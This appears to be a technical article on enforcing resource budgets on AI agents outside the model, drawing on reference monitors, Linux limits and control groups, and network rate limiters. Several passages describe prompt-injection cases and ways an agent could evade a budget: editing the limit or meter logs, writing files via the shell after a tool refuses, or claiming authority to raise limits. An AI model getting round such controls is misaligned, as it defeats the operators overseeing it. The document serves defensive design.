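# Budgets on AI Actions Enforced Outside the Model: Rate Limits, Caps and Who May Raise Them

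## What a budget on a system's actions consists of

A budget on an automated system is a limit on how much the system may use or do, such as the number of messages it may send or the money it may spend. Operating systems set such limits on programs, network services on their clients, and brokers on trading software. Companies now also set them on AI agents, which can send mail, run programs and buy services with little supervision. The designs differ considerably, but the same few terms describe most of them.

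Suppose an online shop lets its customer mail agent send up to 50 messages a day. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model reads some text, picks an action, reads the result and picks again. The model only produces text. When that text contains a *tool call*, a request in an agreed form to do something such as send a certain message to a certain address, ordinary software around the model carries it out. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a tool call to a system call, the fixed interface through which a program gets an operating system to open a file or start another program. The paper calls the software that runs the model and executes its calls the *harness*.

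The shop's agent reads mail from strangers, which exposes it to *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions someone has placed in the material it reads. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that should only summarise an email but instead sends out its user's account number, because the email contained an instruction to do so. One hostile message could make the shop's agent send a series of unwanted emails.

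### The four parts

"Fifty messages a day" sounds like a single thing, but four things have to be in place before it holds.

- The *limit* is the number 50, stored where the other parts can read it.
- The *meter* is the component that counts what the agent has used. In the shop it is a counter on the mail server, which goes up by one with each message and returns to zero at midnight.
- The *enforcement point* is the place that every action must pass and where software can refuse it. Here that is the mail server again.
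- The *authority to raise* is the power to increase the limit, and whoever holds it. The shop's support manager can change 50 to 80 in a busy week, on a settings page that requires her own login.

If *L* is the limit, *u* the amount already used and *c* the amount the next action would use, the server allows the action when *u* + *c* ≤ *L* and then adds *c* to *u*. With a limit of 50 messages, the server allows the 50th and refuses the 51st.

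The server has to do this before the message leaves. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor around agents, points out that an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible as soon as it is sent, so a count taken afterwards could only record the excess. The server also has to keep some state between calls, since the fifty-first message may look exactly like the first. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the monitor intercepts a tool call, works out what state it would lead to, and then either blocks the call and keeps the old state or runs the call and records the new one.

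An agent that controls any one of the four parts can get around the budget, even if the other three are out of its reach. If it can write to the file that holds the limit, it can change 50 to 500, and the server will enforce 500. If it controls the meter, perhaps because the server relies on a count that the agent reports, it can send 60 messages while the meter shows 20. Li and colleagues found a version of this weakness in coding agents, whose activity logs sit in files that the agents' own tools can modify. An agent would be able to change the count on any meter that read from such a log. If the agent can edit the program that enforces the limit, or has some other way to send mail, it can exceed the limit even when the count is accurate. And if the agent has the authority to raise the limit, perhaps because the settings page accepts its account as an administrator's, it can do so by the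 proper procedure. This failure is the hardest to notice afterwards, because the records show a valid change by an authorised account.

The agent can still read its budget without being able to change it. If it can see that it has twelve messages left, it can save them for urgent customers. It also needs to be told when a message is refused, as *Kairos* notes, or it will continue as if the message had been sent.

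### Totals, rates and what to count

A *cap*, or quota, limits a total, such as 50 messages or 20 dollars for the whole job. A *rate limit* restricts the amount per unit of time, such as 10 requests a second. Fifty messages a day is a rate limit with a long window. It works like a cap within each day, but it allows 1,500 messages over thirty days, whereas a cap of 50 would allow only 50. The agent could still send all 50 of a day's messages in the first minute after midnight. A shop that wants to prevent this could also set a shorter limit, perhaps five a minute.

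Every rate limit needs a clock as part of its meter. Li and colleagues point out that agents have no trusted clock of their own, since the date reaches the model as text. In their tests of three coding agents, a false date written in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, apparently because a model that can check the system clock does so. But the agents accepted a false time returned by a tool in all 15 runs. Timing a daily limit by the mail server's own clock avoids relying on the agent's idea of the time, which outsiders can sometimes alter.

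A budget's unit matters as much as its size. Actions are the easiest thing to count, because each uses one unit of the budget, and that is known in advance. But the message count is the same for 50 plain replies of 2 kilobytes, which total 100 kilobytes, and 50 replies with 20-megabyte attachments, which total a gigabyte. A budget meant to limit how much data leaves the company therefore has to count bytes.

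Time is harder to budget because nobody knows how long an action will take until it ends. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives pseudocode for one solution, which sets a time budget for each call and another for the whole session. Ordinary software outside the model refuses a call if the session's time has run out. Otherwise it gives the call a deadline equal to the per-call budget or the time left in the session, whichever is shorter. When the call ends, the software adds the elapsed time to the session's total. If the budgets are ten minutes per call and sixty per session, and fifty-five minutes have been used, the next call gets five minutes.

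Tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes and that its users pay for, raise the same difficulty, since the length of an answer is unknown until the model has written it. Operating systems have long rationed processor time and memory, but Li and colleagues observe that tokens are both computing work and a financial charge, so a program that exhausts them causes a financial loss. A budget in money counts tokens in the same unit as everything else the agent buys, provided the meter has the right prices.

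### Hard and soft limits

Outside machinery enforces a *hard limit* whatever the limited system does. A *soft limit* is one that the system knows of, or can override, and that its operator expects it to respect. In the shop, an instruction to the agent to send no more than 50 messages a day is a soft limit, while a mail server that refuses the fifty-first message enforces a hard one. A shop can sensibly use both by instructing the agent to stay under 40 and setting the server to stop at 50. Whether a limit is hard also depends on the person or program. The server's limit of 50 is hard for the agent but soft for the manager, who can change it whenever she likes.

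Saltzer and Schroeder drew a similar distinction in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Many systems of their day, they wrote, had features to prevent mistakes but nothing to stop a determined user. Such features are useful, and may work well enough that any breach was probably deliberate, but Saltzer and Schroeder thought it wrong to claim that these features provide any security.

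### The reference monitor

An engineer can test whether a limit is hard, and the standard test comes from military computing. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, examined how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Anderson was concerned about a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the machine from inside. He based his solution on the *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. He set three requirements for any implementation of a reference monitor.

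The component that checks the budget must be tamper-proof, because otherwise the agent could get around its checks. In the shop, the agent must not be able to alter the server's code, its counter or the stored limit.

The system must always invoke the check. Anderson reasoned that if the check is switched off for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. Suppose the agent can start the shop's newsletter program, which may send mail without the count. The newsletter program is then part of the enforcement point, though its author probably didn't think of it as such.

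The mechanism that enforces the budget must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise no one can know that it works in every case. A counter and a comparison easily meet this requirement, but a second language model that judges whether the day's mail looks excessive does not. Li and colleagues add that such a judge reads text that the agent controls.

Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the machine did not always invoke its monitor. The operating system did not meet the requirements as a monitor either, because it then had between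 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

The same requirements separate soft from hard limits on agents. Li and colleagues judge that a rule written in an agent's instructions meets none of them. The model may not follow the rule, injected text arrives in the same input and can override it, and nobody can verify the rule's effect in advance because it depends on a neural network. Checks outside the model can do better, but only on the paths they cover. In the coding agents Li and colleagues tested, when a file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the command line. The shop would have the same problem if its mail tool counted messages correctly but the agent had a second way to send mail.

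Anderson also acknowledged that the concept assumes the system has correctly identified every user, the hardware works and the machine is physically secure. The first assumption matters for the authority to raise a budget, because even a flawless counter is no help if someone else can raise the limit with the manager's password.

### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder made it a design principle that the check must always run. They called it *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They also described consequences of the principle that are easy to miss, under the heading *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, and each has a counterpart in the shop.

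The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. If the mail server holds its count only in memory and restarts at noon, the agent gets another 50 messages. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify where each request comes from, since an agent that can send from a colleague's account uses that colleague's budget. It also calls for caution about saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the mail tool saved the limit at nine o'clock and the manager cut it to 10 messages at eleven, the saved limit is wrong.

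Dongol, restating complete mediation for agents, requires that the model reach its tools only through the monitor and that the monitor decide one request at a time, putting parallel calls into some order. Otherwise, an agent could exceed a cap by making several calls at once. If the cap is 50 messages a day and 49 have gone out, the monitor could check two simultaneous calls against the count of 49 and allow both, bringing the total to 51.

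Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that a rule is only as firm as the rule about who may change it. They imagined someone asking whether a user called O'Hara could read a certain file. Checking O'Hara's present access is not enough, because O'Hara may be able to change the file's access rule, or change who may change it, and so on upward. The shop likewise has to check whether its agent can edit the 50, and whether it can add its own account to the list of people who may edit the 50. A limit is hard for the agent only if the answer is no at every level.

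### Budget and permission

A permission determines whether a system may do something at all, while a budget limits how much of it the system may do. Dongol models them as two kinds of monitor. A capability monitor keeps a set of tools and allows a call if the tool is in the set. A budget monitor allows a fixed number of calls to the Send tool in each run. A budget of zero messages is equivalent to no permission to send, and a permission without a budget allows unlimited messages. Between these extremes, a budget limits the number of messages but not their content, so 50 apologies for late parcels count the same as 50 copies of the customer list.

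In two of Dongol's machine-checked examples, an agent carries out a plan fixed in advance. In *Budget Race*, the agent may send only one message, and an injected instruction makes it send out a private reset code before the planned reply. The monitor then refuses the legitimate reply because the budget is used up. The agent stays within its budget, but the code still leaks and the user's task fails. In *Budget First*, the agent sends its planned message before reading anything from outside, so no budget is left for an injected call. Dongol therefore advises using up budgets before untrusted content arrives. The shop's agent cannot follow this advice because it has to read a customer's message before answering.

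A permission that a person grants for one use has the same weakness. Dongol shows that if the manager approves the next use of the Send tool, an injected message can use up the approval before the intended reply is sent. He therefore recommends approving the exact message instead of the tool. Some newer designs check both the amount and the content. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that one called ToolFence checks where the sensitive values in a call came from and whether the call stays within its assigned budget.

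## Operating-system limits that a process cannot raise

Unix has enforced budgets on running programs, or *processes*, since at least 4.3BSD, a version from the 1980s, and Linux has a similar design. The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, enforces these budgets. A process can do arithmetic in its own memory unaided, but it needs the kernel to open a file, obtain more memory or start another process. The kernel also decides which process runs on which processor, and for how long. This puts it roughly where Anderson wanted his reference monitor, and it already counts much of what these budgets limit.

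### Two values for each resource

The Linux manual's *getrlimit(2)* page describes the system calls that read and set a process's resource limits. Each process has two limits for every resource, such as processor time, memory, open files or the size of the files it creates. The kernel enforces the *soft limit*, and the *hard limit* is the maximum value the soft limit can take. An ordinary process may set its soft limit anywhere from zero to the hard limit. It may also lower its hard limit, but it cannot raise it again.

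Suppose a process starts with a soft limit of 1,000 open files and a hard limit of 4,000. If it tries to exceed the soft limit, the kernel returns an error. The process can then raise its soft limit to 4,000 with a single call and open more files. If it later lowers both limits to 2,000, any attempt to raise the hard limit, even to 2,001, fails with a permission error.

The Unix soft limit is thus firmer than an instruction in an agent's prompt. But because the process can raise it, it mainly guards against accidents, such as a bug that opens files in a loop. Only the hard limit restrains a program that deliberately raises its soft limit to use more.

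The exception is a process with the privilege `CAP_SYS_RESOURCE`, which may change either number freely. The process must hold this privilege for the whole machine, so a program with administrator powers only inside its own container does not qualify. A process with the privilege can also raise the limits of another running process, which lets an administrator extend a long job without restarting it.

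A new process inherits the limits of the process that started it, and keeps them if it replaces its own program with another. An operator can therefore limit a program she doesn't trust by starting it from a small launcher that first lowers its own hard limits, so that they apply from the program's first instruction. The `ulimit` command in a Unix shell works this way.

### Sixty seconds, ten times over

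A child process inherits its parent's limit but not the usage counted against it. According to the Linux manual's *fork(2)* page, which covers the call that creates a process, the kernel resets the child's processor-time counters to zero. If a program limited to 60 seconds of processor time starts ten children, they can use 600 seconds together without any process exceeding its limit, and they can start children of their own. Per-process memory limits have the same gap, since ten processes limited to a gigabyte each can use ten gigabytes. The same problem arises when AI agents pass work to sub-agents.

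Linux also limits the number of processes, which the kernel counts per user. It counts only the processes that exist at the moment, so a program that may have ten children at once can start a new one whenever an old one ends, and each gets a fresh 60 seconds. The count also includes the user's unrelated programs, so a low limit can stop them from starting new processes.

### One account for all descendants

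Linux uses *control groups* to limit many processes together. *Security of OS-level virtualization technologies* (2014) describes them as an attempt to address the drawbacks of per-process limits. Heo (2015) documents the current version in *Control Group v2*.

The groups form a tree, and each group appears as a directory whose files hold its settings and counts. Every process belongs to exactly one group, and a new process starts in the group of the process that created it. The file `memory.current` shows how much memory the group and all its subgroups are using, and `memory.max` holds the limit. If that limit is one gigabyte, the program and its children share that gigabyte, however many children it creates.

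An outside program that adds up child processes' resource use by scanning the process list can miss a process that starts and ends between scans. Wendler (2026), who maintains the benchmarking tool BenchExec, calls control groups the only solution on Linux that handles several processes without this race condition.

Control groups limit processor time less completely than memory. The file `cpu.max` sets a rate limit, as an amount of processor time per period. An entry of 50,000 microseconds in every 100,000 limits the group to half a processor. The program and its children then need at least two minutes to use 60 seconds of processor time, but they can run indefinitely and use 43,200 seconds in a day. No control-group file caps the total, though the kernel records it in `cpu.stat` for all processes in the group and its subgroups.

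An operator therefore needs a supervising program outside the group to stop the whole family at 60 seconds of processor time. The supervisor checks the total periodically and writes a 1 to the file `cgroup.kill` once it reaches 60. The kernel then kills every process in the group, including any that are just starting. Because the supervisor only checks periodically, the group can slightly exceed the limit. If it checks once a second while ten children run on ten processors, they can use ten more seconds of processor time between checks and finish near 70. Also limiting the group's rate to one processor cuts the possible excess to about a second.

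### Dividing a budget without enlarging it

An administrator often wants to let a user or a program manage its own share of a machine, which Heo's documentation calls *delegation*. The administrator gives the user write access to the group's directory, to the files that list its processes and threads, and to the file that chooses which resources it divides among subgroups. The user does not get write access to `memory.max`, `cpu.max` and the other limit files. Those files divide up the parent group's resources, so they belong to the parent even though they are in the child's directory.

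Suppose a department gives a research team a group with 8 gigabytes of memory, and the team creates two subgroups with limits of 6 and 4. The kernel accepts a total of 10 because not every group will need its full share at once. But when the two subgroups together reach 8 gigabytes, the department's limit applies. If the team raised a subgroup's limit to 100 gigabytes, it would still have only 8 in total, since a limit lower in the hierarchy cannot override one above it.

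The team could still try to move a process into another group with a looser limit. To do so, a user needs write access to the process lists of both the destination group and the nearest group above both source and destination. If the destination is outside the team's group, that common group is above the point of delegation, where the team lacks write access, so the kernel refuses the move. It refuses even if the administrator has delegated both the source and destination groups to the same user.

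The owner of a Unix file can change its permissions, so the administrator must also keep ownership of the limit files, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's point about O'Hara. For containers, Linux has a stricter option called `nsdelegate`, which makes the kernel reject writes from inside a container to the limit files of the container's top group.

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same structure to coding agents. Its prototype puts each agent in a group and each command the agent runs in a temporary subgroup. Before running a command, the agent can declare whether it expects to need a lot of memory or a little, and the software sets the subgroup's threshold accordingly. An agent that always declared high memory needs would get looser thresholds for its commands, but any limit on its own group would still apply.

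### Refusing, slowing and killing

Linux responds in different ways when a process or group reaches a limit, depending on the resource.

| Limit | Applies to | What the kernel does | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open files | One process | Returns an error | One failed operation |
| Address space | One process | Returns an error to most requests for memory | One failed operation, or a crash |
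| Number of processes | One user, or one group through `pids.max` | Refuses to start another | One failed operation |
| Total processor time | One process | Sends warnings from the soft limit on, kills at the hard limit | Unsaved work |
| Rate of processor time (`cpu.max`) | One group | Suspends the group until the next period | Time |
| Rate of disk traffic (`io.max`) | One group | Delays reads and writes | Time |
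| Memory threshold (`memory.high`) | One group | Slows the group and reclaims memory | Time |
| Memory ceiling (`memory.max`) | One group | Kills a process if it cannot free memory | Unsaved work |

Refusing a request disrupts a well-written program least, because the program can close a file it no longer needs or report the problem. But the program has to check for errors, and many programs handle a shortage of memory badly. Refusal also works only for resources that a process requests. A process uses processor time without requesting it, so the kernel has to suspend or kill the process to enforce a limit.

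Suspending a program preserves the work it has done. *SchedBlame* (2026) describes how Linux stops running a group of processes once the group has used its processor quota for the period, and resumes them when the quota refills. The program needs no code to handle this, and the only symptom may be that it runs slowly, so an overly tight limit can be hard to recognise.

Slowing a process works less well for memory, because it doesn't free the memory the process already uses. Above `memory.high`, the kernel delays the group's processes and tries to reclaim their memory, for instance by discarding cached copies of files. It never kills a process for crossing this threshold, and in extreme conditions the group can exceed it. Heo recommends `memory.high` when an outside program watches the group and decides whether to grant more memory or end the job. `memory.max` is the backstop for buggy or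 malicious programs whose memory use keeps growing, though usage may briefly exceed this limit too.

Killing a process is the most disruptive way to enforce a limit, and users try to avoid it. Heo recounts that when the main memory limit was strict, most people set it too loosely, because memory needs are hard to estimate and a low guess killed the job. For processor time, Linux warns a process before killing it. A process with a soft limit of 50 seconds and a hard limit of 60 gets a signal at 50 and then one every second. By default the first signal ends the process, but a program can catch it and use the remaining seconds to save its work.

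Zheng and colleagues found that a fixed memory limit fits an AI coding agent badly. They ran Claude Code on programming tasks 144 times, using two different models. The agent itself used a steady 185 megabytes or so, but the commands it ran, especially test suites, pushed usage far higher for a second or two. In the most extreme run, usage averaged 264 megabytes and peaked at 4,060. A limit set at the peak leaves over 90 per cent of the memory idle most of the time, while a limit near the average gets the job killed at the first burst.

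A killed agent also loses more than most programs do. Restarting it is slow, since starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48 per cent of a task's total time. The restarted agent may not repeat its earlier work. Three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. The kill also destroys the conversation the model had built up. Zheng and colleagues treat this loss as unavoidable, which seems too strong, because a harness that saved the conversation to disk after each step could restore most of it.

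The prototype slows low-priority agents first and then freezes them, which stops their processes but keeps their memory intact. A small test replayed three recorded memory traces at fifty times the original speed, with 1,100 megabytes available for a combined demand of about 1,233. The kernel killed one of the three processes without the prototype, but all three finished with it, and the high-priority one took 2.8 per cent longer. No live agent took part, so the test does not show how an agent would behave when its commands suddenly slow down.

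### Excess privileges and uncounted resources

Most of these guarantees assume an ordinary process. The Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page states that the kernel skips all permission checks for a process running as the superuser, the account with full control of a Unix machine. If an operator runs an agent as superuser directly on the host, the agent can write a new number into `memory.max`, and the per-user limit on processes does not apply to it. People often run software this way to avoid permission errors during installation, and they see nothing wrong until the program changes a limit.

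A limit can also be missing without anyone noticing. Control-group limits default to "max", which means no limit, and an administrator must enable control of each resource before setting its limits. The manual for `getrlimit` lists several cases in which a process did not get the limit it tried to set. Some older kernels treat a processor-time limit of zero as no limit. On 32-bit machines, older versions of the standard library silently removed a limit if it was too large for the kernel's number format. Linux still returns no error when an attempt to set the processor-time limit fails. An operator who depends on a limit should therefore read it back after setting it, and preferably run a test program that tries to exceed it.

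These limits do not cover all resource use. Heo describes the tracking of memory as "not completely water-tight". The memory count leaves out *huge pages*, large blocks that databases often use, unless an administrator has turned on an option. `cpu.max` does not cover real-time processes, which the kernel schedules ahead of ordinary ones. When two groups use the same piece of memory, the kernel counts it against only one of them, and which one depends partly on chance.

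Limits on disk writes had a larger gap. Linux usually holds written data in memory and sends it to the disk later, when the kernel may no longer have a record of which group wrote it. *Container Resource Allocation versus Performance of Data-intensive Applications on Different Cloud Servers* (2023) lists these buffered writes among the things that control groups did not throttle. Version 2 of control groups can attribute them to the right group, but only on five filesystems. On any other filesystem, the kernel attributes them to the root group, which has no limits.

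A process can also get a program outside its group to do work for it. If it asks a job scheduler to run a command later, the scheduler starts that command as a new process in the scheduler's group, so almost none of the work counts toward the limited program's recorded usage. As with the shop's newsletter program, the operator has to find every service that the limited program can reach and either block it or limit it too.

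The largest remote service an AI agent uses is usually the model itself. In Zheng and colleagues' runs with a cloud model, the agent used an average of 13 per cent of one processor on its local machine, because the model ran on the provider's computers. The local machine's kernel can't measure how many tokens the model used or what they cost, so a budget on either must be enforced on the network.

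## Rate limits on network services

A company that offers a service over a network keeps the limit, the meter and the enforcement point on its own machines. Callers can only send requests to those machines. Even a caller with superuser powers on its own computer cannot change the company's meter, so every caller faces a hard limit.

Most network services set rate limits to stay available. Tarjan's *Scaling your API with rate limiters* describes the limits used by the payment company Stripe, which rejected millions of requests in one month, many from customers' runaway test scripts. Because such limits are meant to prevent overload, their designers often accept errors that would be serious in a budget meant to contain an AI agent.

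### The token bucket

Stripe and many other services use an algorithm called the *token bucket*. Each client has a bucket that holds up to *b* credits and gains *r* credits a second until it is full. Each request costs one credit. (Engineers call the credits tokens, but they have nothing to do with the tokens of a language model.)

The server only has to store the client's balance and the time of the last update. When a request arrives, the server takes three steps:

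1. It multiplies the seconds since the last update by *r* and adds the result to the balance.
2. If the balance is now above *b*, it reduces it to *b*.
3. If the balance is at least one, it subtracts one credit and admits the request. Otherwise it refuses the request and subtracts nothing.

With *b* = 100 and *r* = 10, a client that has sent nothing for ten seconds has a full bucket and can send 100 requests at once. The server refuses the 101st, but a tenth of a second later the client has credit for one more.

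Under this rule, the server can admit at most *b* + *r*·*t* requests in any period of *t* seconds. The bucket holds at most *b* credits at the start of the period and gains at most *r*·*t* during it, each admitted request uses one credit, and the balance never falls below zero. A client reaches this maximum if it starts with a full bucket, uses all its credits at once and then uses each new credit as it arrives. In the example, the maximum is 100 + 10 × 60 = 700 requests in a minute and 100 + 10 × 86,400 = 864,100 in a day.

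A rate limit alone therefore restricts speed but still allows a large total, which grows for as long as the client keeps sending requests. A payment service can accept 864,100 requests a day if its servers comfortably handle ten a second, but that many messages from the shop's mail agent would be a disaster.

The shop could lower *r*, but allowing only about 1,000 messages a day would mean adding one credit every 86 seconds, which is slow for an agent with a queue of customers. A second limit with a longer window works better. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard for telling clients about their limits, gives the example of 100 requests a minute combined with 1,000 a day. A client at full speed would reach the daily limit in ten minutes and then have to stop. The draft also recommends adding a short window to a long one, for the same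 reason that the shop might add a limit of five messages a minute to its daily 50.

The algorithm can also deduct different amounts for different requests. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook, gives a general form in which a packet of size *S* needs *S* credits, so deducting one credit per byte limits bandwidth. Airbnb deducts units for each request to one of its databases based on the rows and bytes involved and the time taken. A plain count of requests doesn't account for such differences, including the rising cost of successive calls in an agent's loop.

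### Fixed and sliding windows

A *fixed window* is simpler than a token bucket. The server counts requests and resets the count at the start of each minute. If the limit is 100 a minute, a client can send 100 requests at 12:00:59 and another 100 at 12:01:00. The server admits 200 requests within two seconds, although neither minute's count exceeds 100.

Long windows also cause trouble for careless clients. *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates* (Frank, 2025) describes the limits at Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates for secure websites. Most of its windows lasted a week. Subscribers could use up their allowance in moments by repeating the same request, and then had to wait out the week. In 2022 Let's Encrypt changed one limit so that subscribers earned requests back gradually, which cut the wait to about 1.4 days. It later switched to an algorithm,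 similar to the token bucket, that stores a single timestamp for each limit and client. The server can use that timestamp to calculate how long a refused client has to wait.

An exact *sliding window* stores the time of every request and counts those from the last 60 seconds. It never admits more than 100 requests in any 60 seconds, but its work grows with the traffic. ClassDojo's *Even Better Rate Limiting* reports that deleting old records took longer the more requests a user sent, so the limiter could have helped a single address overload the service.

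Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, describes an estimate that takes fewer computing resources, used at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites. The server counts requests in the current minute and the previous one. If the limit is 50 requests per minute, consider a client that sent 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit.

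Desgats checked the estimate on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources and found that it gave the wrong decision for 0.003 per cent of the requests. But the estimate assumes that clients spread their requests evenly over the previous minute, and a client that knows the formula can exploit this. Under a limit of 100 a minute, it could send 100 requests in the last second of one minute and 98 more when the next minute has one second left, for a total of 198 in about 60 seconds.

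| Method, set to 100 a minute | What the server stores for each client | Most requests in any 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | One count and its reset time | 200, possibly within seconds |
| Exact sliding window | The time of every recent request | 100 |
| Two-count estimate | Two counts | Just under 200, but not all at once |
| Token bucket with 100 credits | A balance and a time | 200, but only 100 at once |

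An operator who wants a token bucket to admit no more than 100 requests in any minute must set the capacity and the refill per minute so that they add up to no more than 100. A capacity of 40 and a refill of one credit a second would work, since 40 + 60 = 100.

### Sharing a count between servers

A busy service spreads its requests over many servers. If the intended limit is 100 requests a minute per client and each of ten servers allows 100, a client can get 1,000 by using all of them. Allowing 10 per server keeps the total at 100, but a client whose requests mostly reach one server is refused long before it has sent 100.

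The usual solution is to keep one central count. Stripe and GitHub both keep theirs in Redis, an in-memory database. Redis's documentation says that each check and update has to happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise, two requests checked at the same time could both pass, and the shop's agent could send a 51st message.

GitHub (2021) describes other ways a shared count can go wrong. Its old limiter stored counts alongside cached data, and when the store filled up, it sometimes deleted counts that were still active, so some clients got a new window early. In the replacement, servers read the counts from copies that could be out of date, so they refused some clients based on an expired window while telling them they had 5,000 requests left. GitHub also counted a request only after finishing it, so a client could exceed its limit while the last permitted request was still running. GitHub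 suggests counting each request at the start and subtracting it later if it turns out not to count toward the limit.

A central count also adds a network round trip to every request. Envoy, a program that relays requests between services, can reduce the load on the central counter with a token bucket on each server, which absorbs large bursts before the counter applies the exact limit (Envoy, *Global rate limiting*).

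Uber decided that a central counter could not keep up with its traffic. Jiang, Gutal and Sheth (2026), in *Uber's Rate Limiting System*, describe a design in which each host reports how many requests it handles per second. Controllers add up the reports and tell the hosts what share of a caller's requests to refuse:

drop ratio = (actual rate − limit) / actual rate

If a caller sends 1,500 requests a second against a limit of 1,000, 500 of them, or one third, are over the limit. Each host then rejects a random third of that caller's requests, so about 1,000 a second get through. The system handles around 80 million requests a second for more than 1,100 services.

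The refusals can lag two to three seconds behind the traffic, and Jiang and colleagues accept that the limit is less accurate for a very short, very high burst. LaunchDarkly, whose servers also synchronise their counts only from time to time, calls the result "mostly correct". Such a limit is reasonable for servers that can survive a few seconds of overload, but it would be a poor way to limit irreversible actions, since an agent could send thousands of messages before the first refusal.

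### When the counter fails

If the shared counter stops responding, the servers can *fail open* and admit every request, or *fail closed* and refuse every request. Tarjan recommends failing open, so that a bug in the limiter or a Redis outage does not affect customers. He also recommends a switch that lets staff turn the limiter off. Uber's limiter fails open too. Both companies run limiters to prevent outages, and failing closed would cause one. Limiters do have serious bugs, and Cloudflare reported one that sent processes into an infinite loop over a period of an hour and 40 minutes.

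A limiter that fails open, letting requests through when it can't check the count, may stop working when traffic is heaviest, and a client may be able to cause the failure by sending enough requests. A slow counter can have the same effect as a broken one, because Envoy waits only 20 milliseconds for the counter's response unless the operator sets another time, according to its *Rate limit (proto)*. An operator who prefers to fail closed can turn on `failure_mode_deny`, which makes Envoy return an error when the check fails, according to Envoy's *Rate limit*.

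Envoy's filter for permission checks has the opposite setting, `failure_mode_allow`, described in DigitalOcean's guide to Envoy. With this filter, unchecked requests get through only if the operator explicitly allows them.

A budget meant to contain an agent should usually fail closed as well. If the shop's mail counter is down for ten minutes and the server refuses all mail from the agent, some customers wait ten minutes longer for a reply. If the server admits everything, a hostile instruction can make the agent send any number of messages. As a compromise, each server can fall back on a small limit of its own. Ten servers that each allow two messages a minute would admit at most 200 in those ten minutes, if they use exact sliding windows.

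### Whom to count

A service also has to decide which requests belong to the same client. It can identify clients by network address, by account, or by API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012), the standard that defines the usual response to a client over its limit, leaves this choice to the server.

Limiting requests by IP address is convenient because it requires no login, but a whole office may share one address, and a single attacker may use many. Yadav reports in *Fixed Window, Leaky Bucket, Sliding Window* that 4,300 attempts to log in with stolen passwords came from 58 addresses in one hour. Each address made 74 attempts on average, and all stayed under their limits. The limiter had never refused a request. A second limit on total attempts across all addresses would have caught the attack.

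Someone with *k* identities can make *k* × (*b* + *r*·*t*) requests. With the earlier bucket of 100 credits and a refill of ten a second, 58 addresses allow about 50 million requests a day. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to get another identity. If customers can create API keys for free, a limit per key barely restricts them.

A service can make a rate limit harder to avoid by counting something that costs money. When Let's Encrypt started, it didn't ask subscribers for contact details or a verified email address, so a limit per subscriber would have been easy to avoid. Frank explains that Let's Encrypt instead limited certificates per registered domain, because domains are scarce and cost money. A service can also put a common limit above the separate ones, as Linux control groups do for child processes. Ten sub-agents with a key each would then share one budget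 for their owner's account.

Counting too broadly also causes problems. If the shop's mail agent and its order system share a key, a loop in the agent can use up the allowance the order system needs.

### What refused callers do

A server normally refuses a request over the limit with the status code 429, "Too Many Requests", and can add a `Retry-After` field giving the time to wait. Nottingham and Fielding note that sending these responses uses resources, so a server under attack may do better to drop connections. Polli and colleagues' draft adds fields that give a client's remaining quota and the period it covers. The draft treats these fields as hints, since the server can still refuse a client that has quota left. Nothing in the draft stops a client from exceeding its quota, so the server still has to enforce the limit.

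A client that retries immediately makes an overload worse. Uber's *Better Load Balancing* reports surges of 10 to 100 times caused by one misconfigured caller in a chain of services. Retries multiply along such a chain. If three services in the chain each make up to four attempts, one failure at the far end can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests there.

A well-behaved client waits longer after each refusal, for instance one second, then two, four and eight, and adds a random amount to each wait. Polli and colleagues describe a daily quota that resets at 18:00. If the server sends every client the exact time left until the reset, many of them will probably return at the same moment, so Polli and colleagues suggest varying the times it sends.

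Stripe also limits how many requests a user can have in progress at once. Tarjan gives 20 as an example. Users had often tired of waiting for slow requests and sent them again, which slowed the servers further. The limit ended this problem on the parts of the service that use the most resources.

Some clients keep retrying requests that will never succeed. Frank reports that nearly half of all certificate orders at Let's Encrypt came from "zombie clients", often programs still requesting certificates for expired domains. A rate limit alone would let them retry forever at the permitted rate. Let's Encrypt now counts consecutive failures for each account-domain pair and pauses further attempts after too many.

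### Limits that follow the traffic

A service's staff normally have the authority to raise its limits, but Uber has automated much of this work. Jiang and colleagues explain that limits set by hand soon went out of date, becoming either so strict that they blocked healthy traffic or so loose that they protected nothing. A program now uses the past weeks' traffic to set limits at the historical peaks plus some headroom, and then applies them.

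This suits a growing business, but it also gives callers some influence over their own limits. If the headroom were 20 per cent and a caller always used its full allowance, each revision could raise the limit by a fifth. After 13 revisions, the limit would be more than ten times the original, even though nobody had approved an increase of that size. Uber also assigns some callers fixed quotas under contracts or operational agreements, and a fixed quota is safer for an agent that its operator wants to contain.

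## Trading limits after the Knight Capital losses

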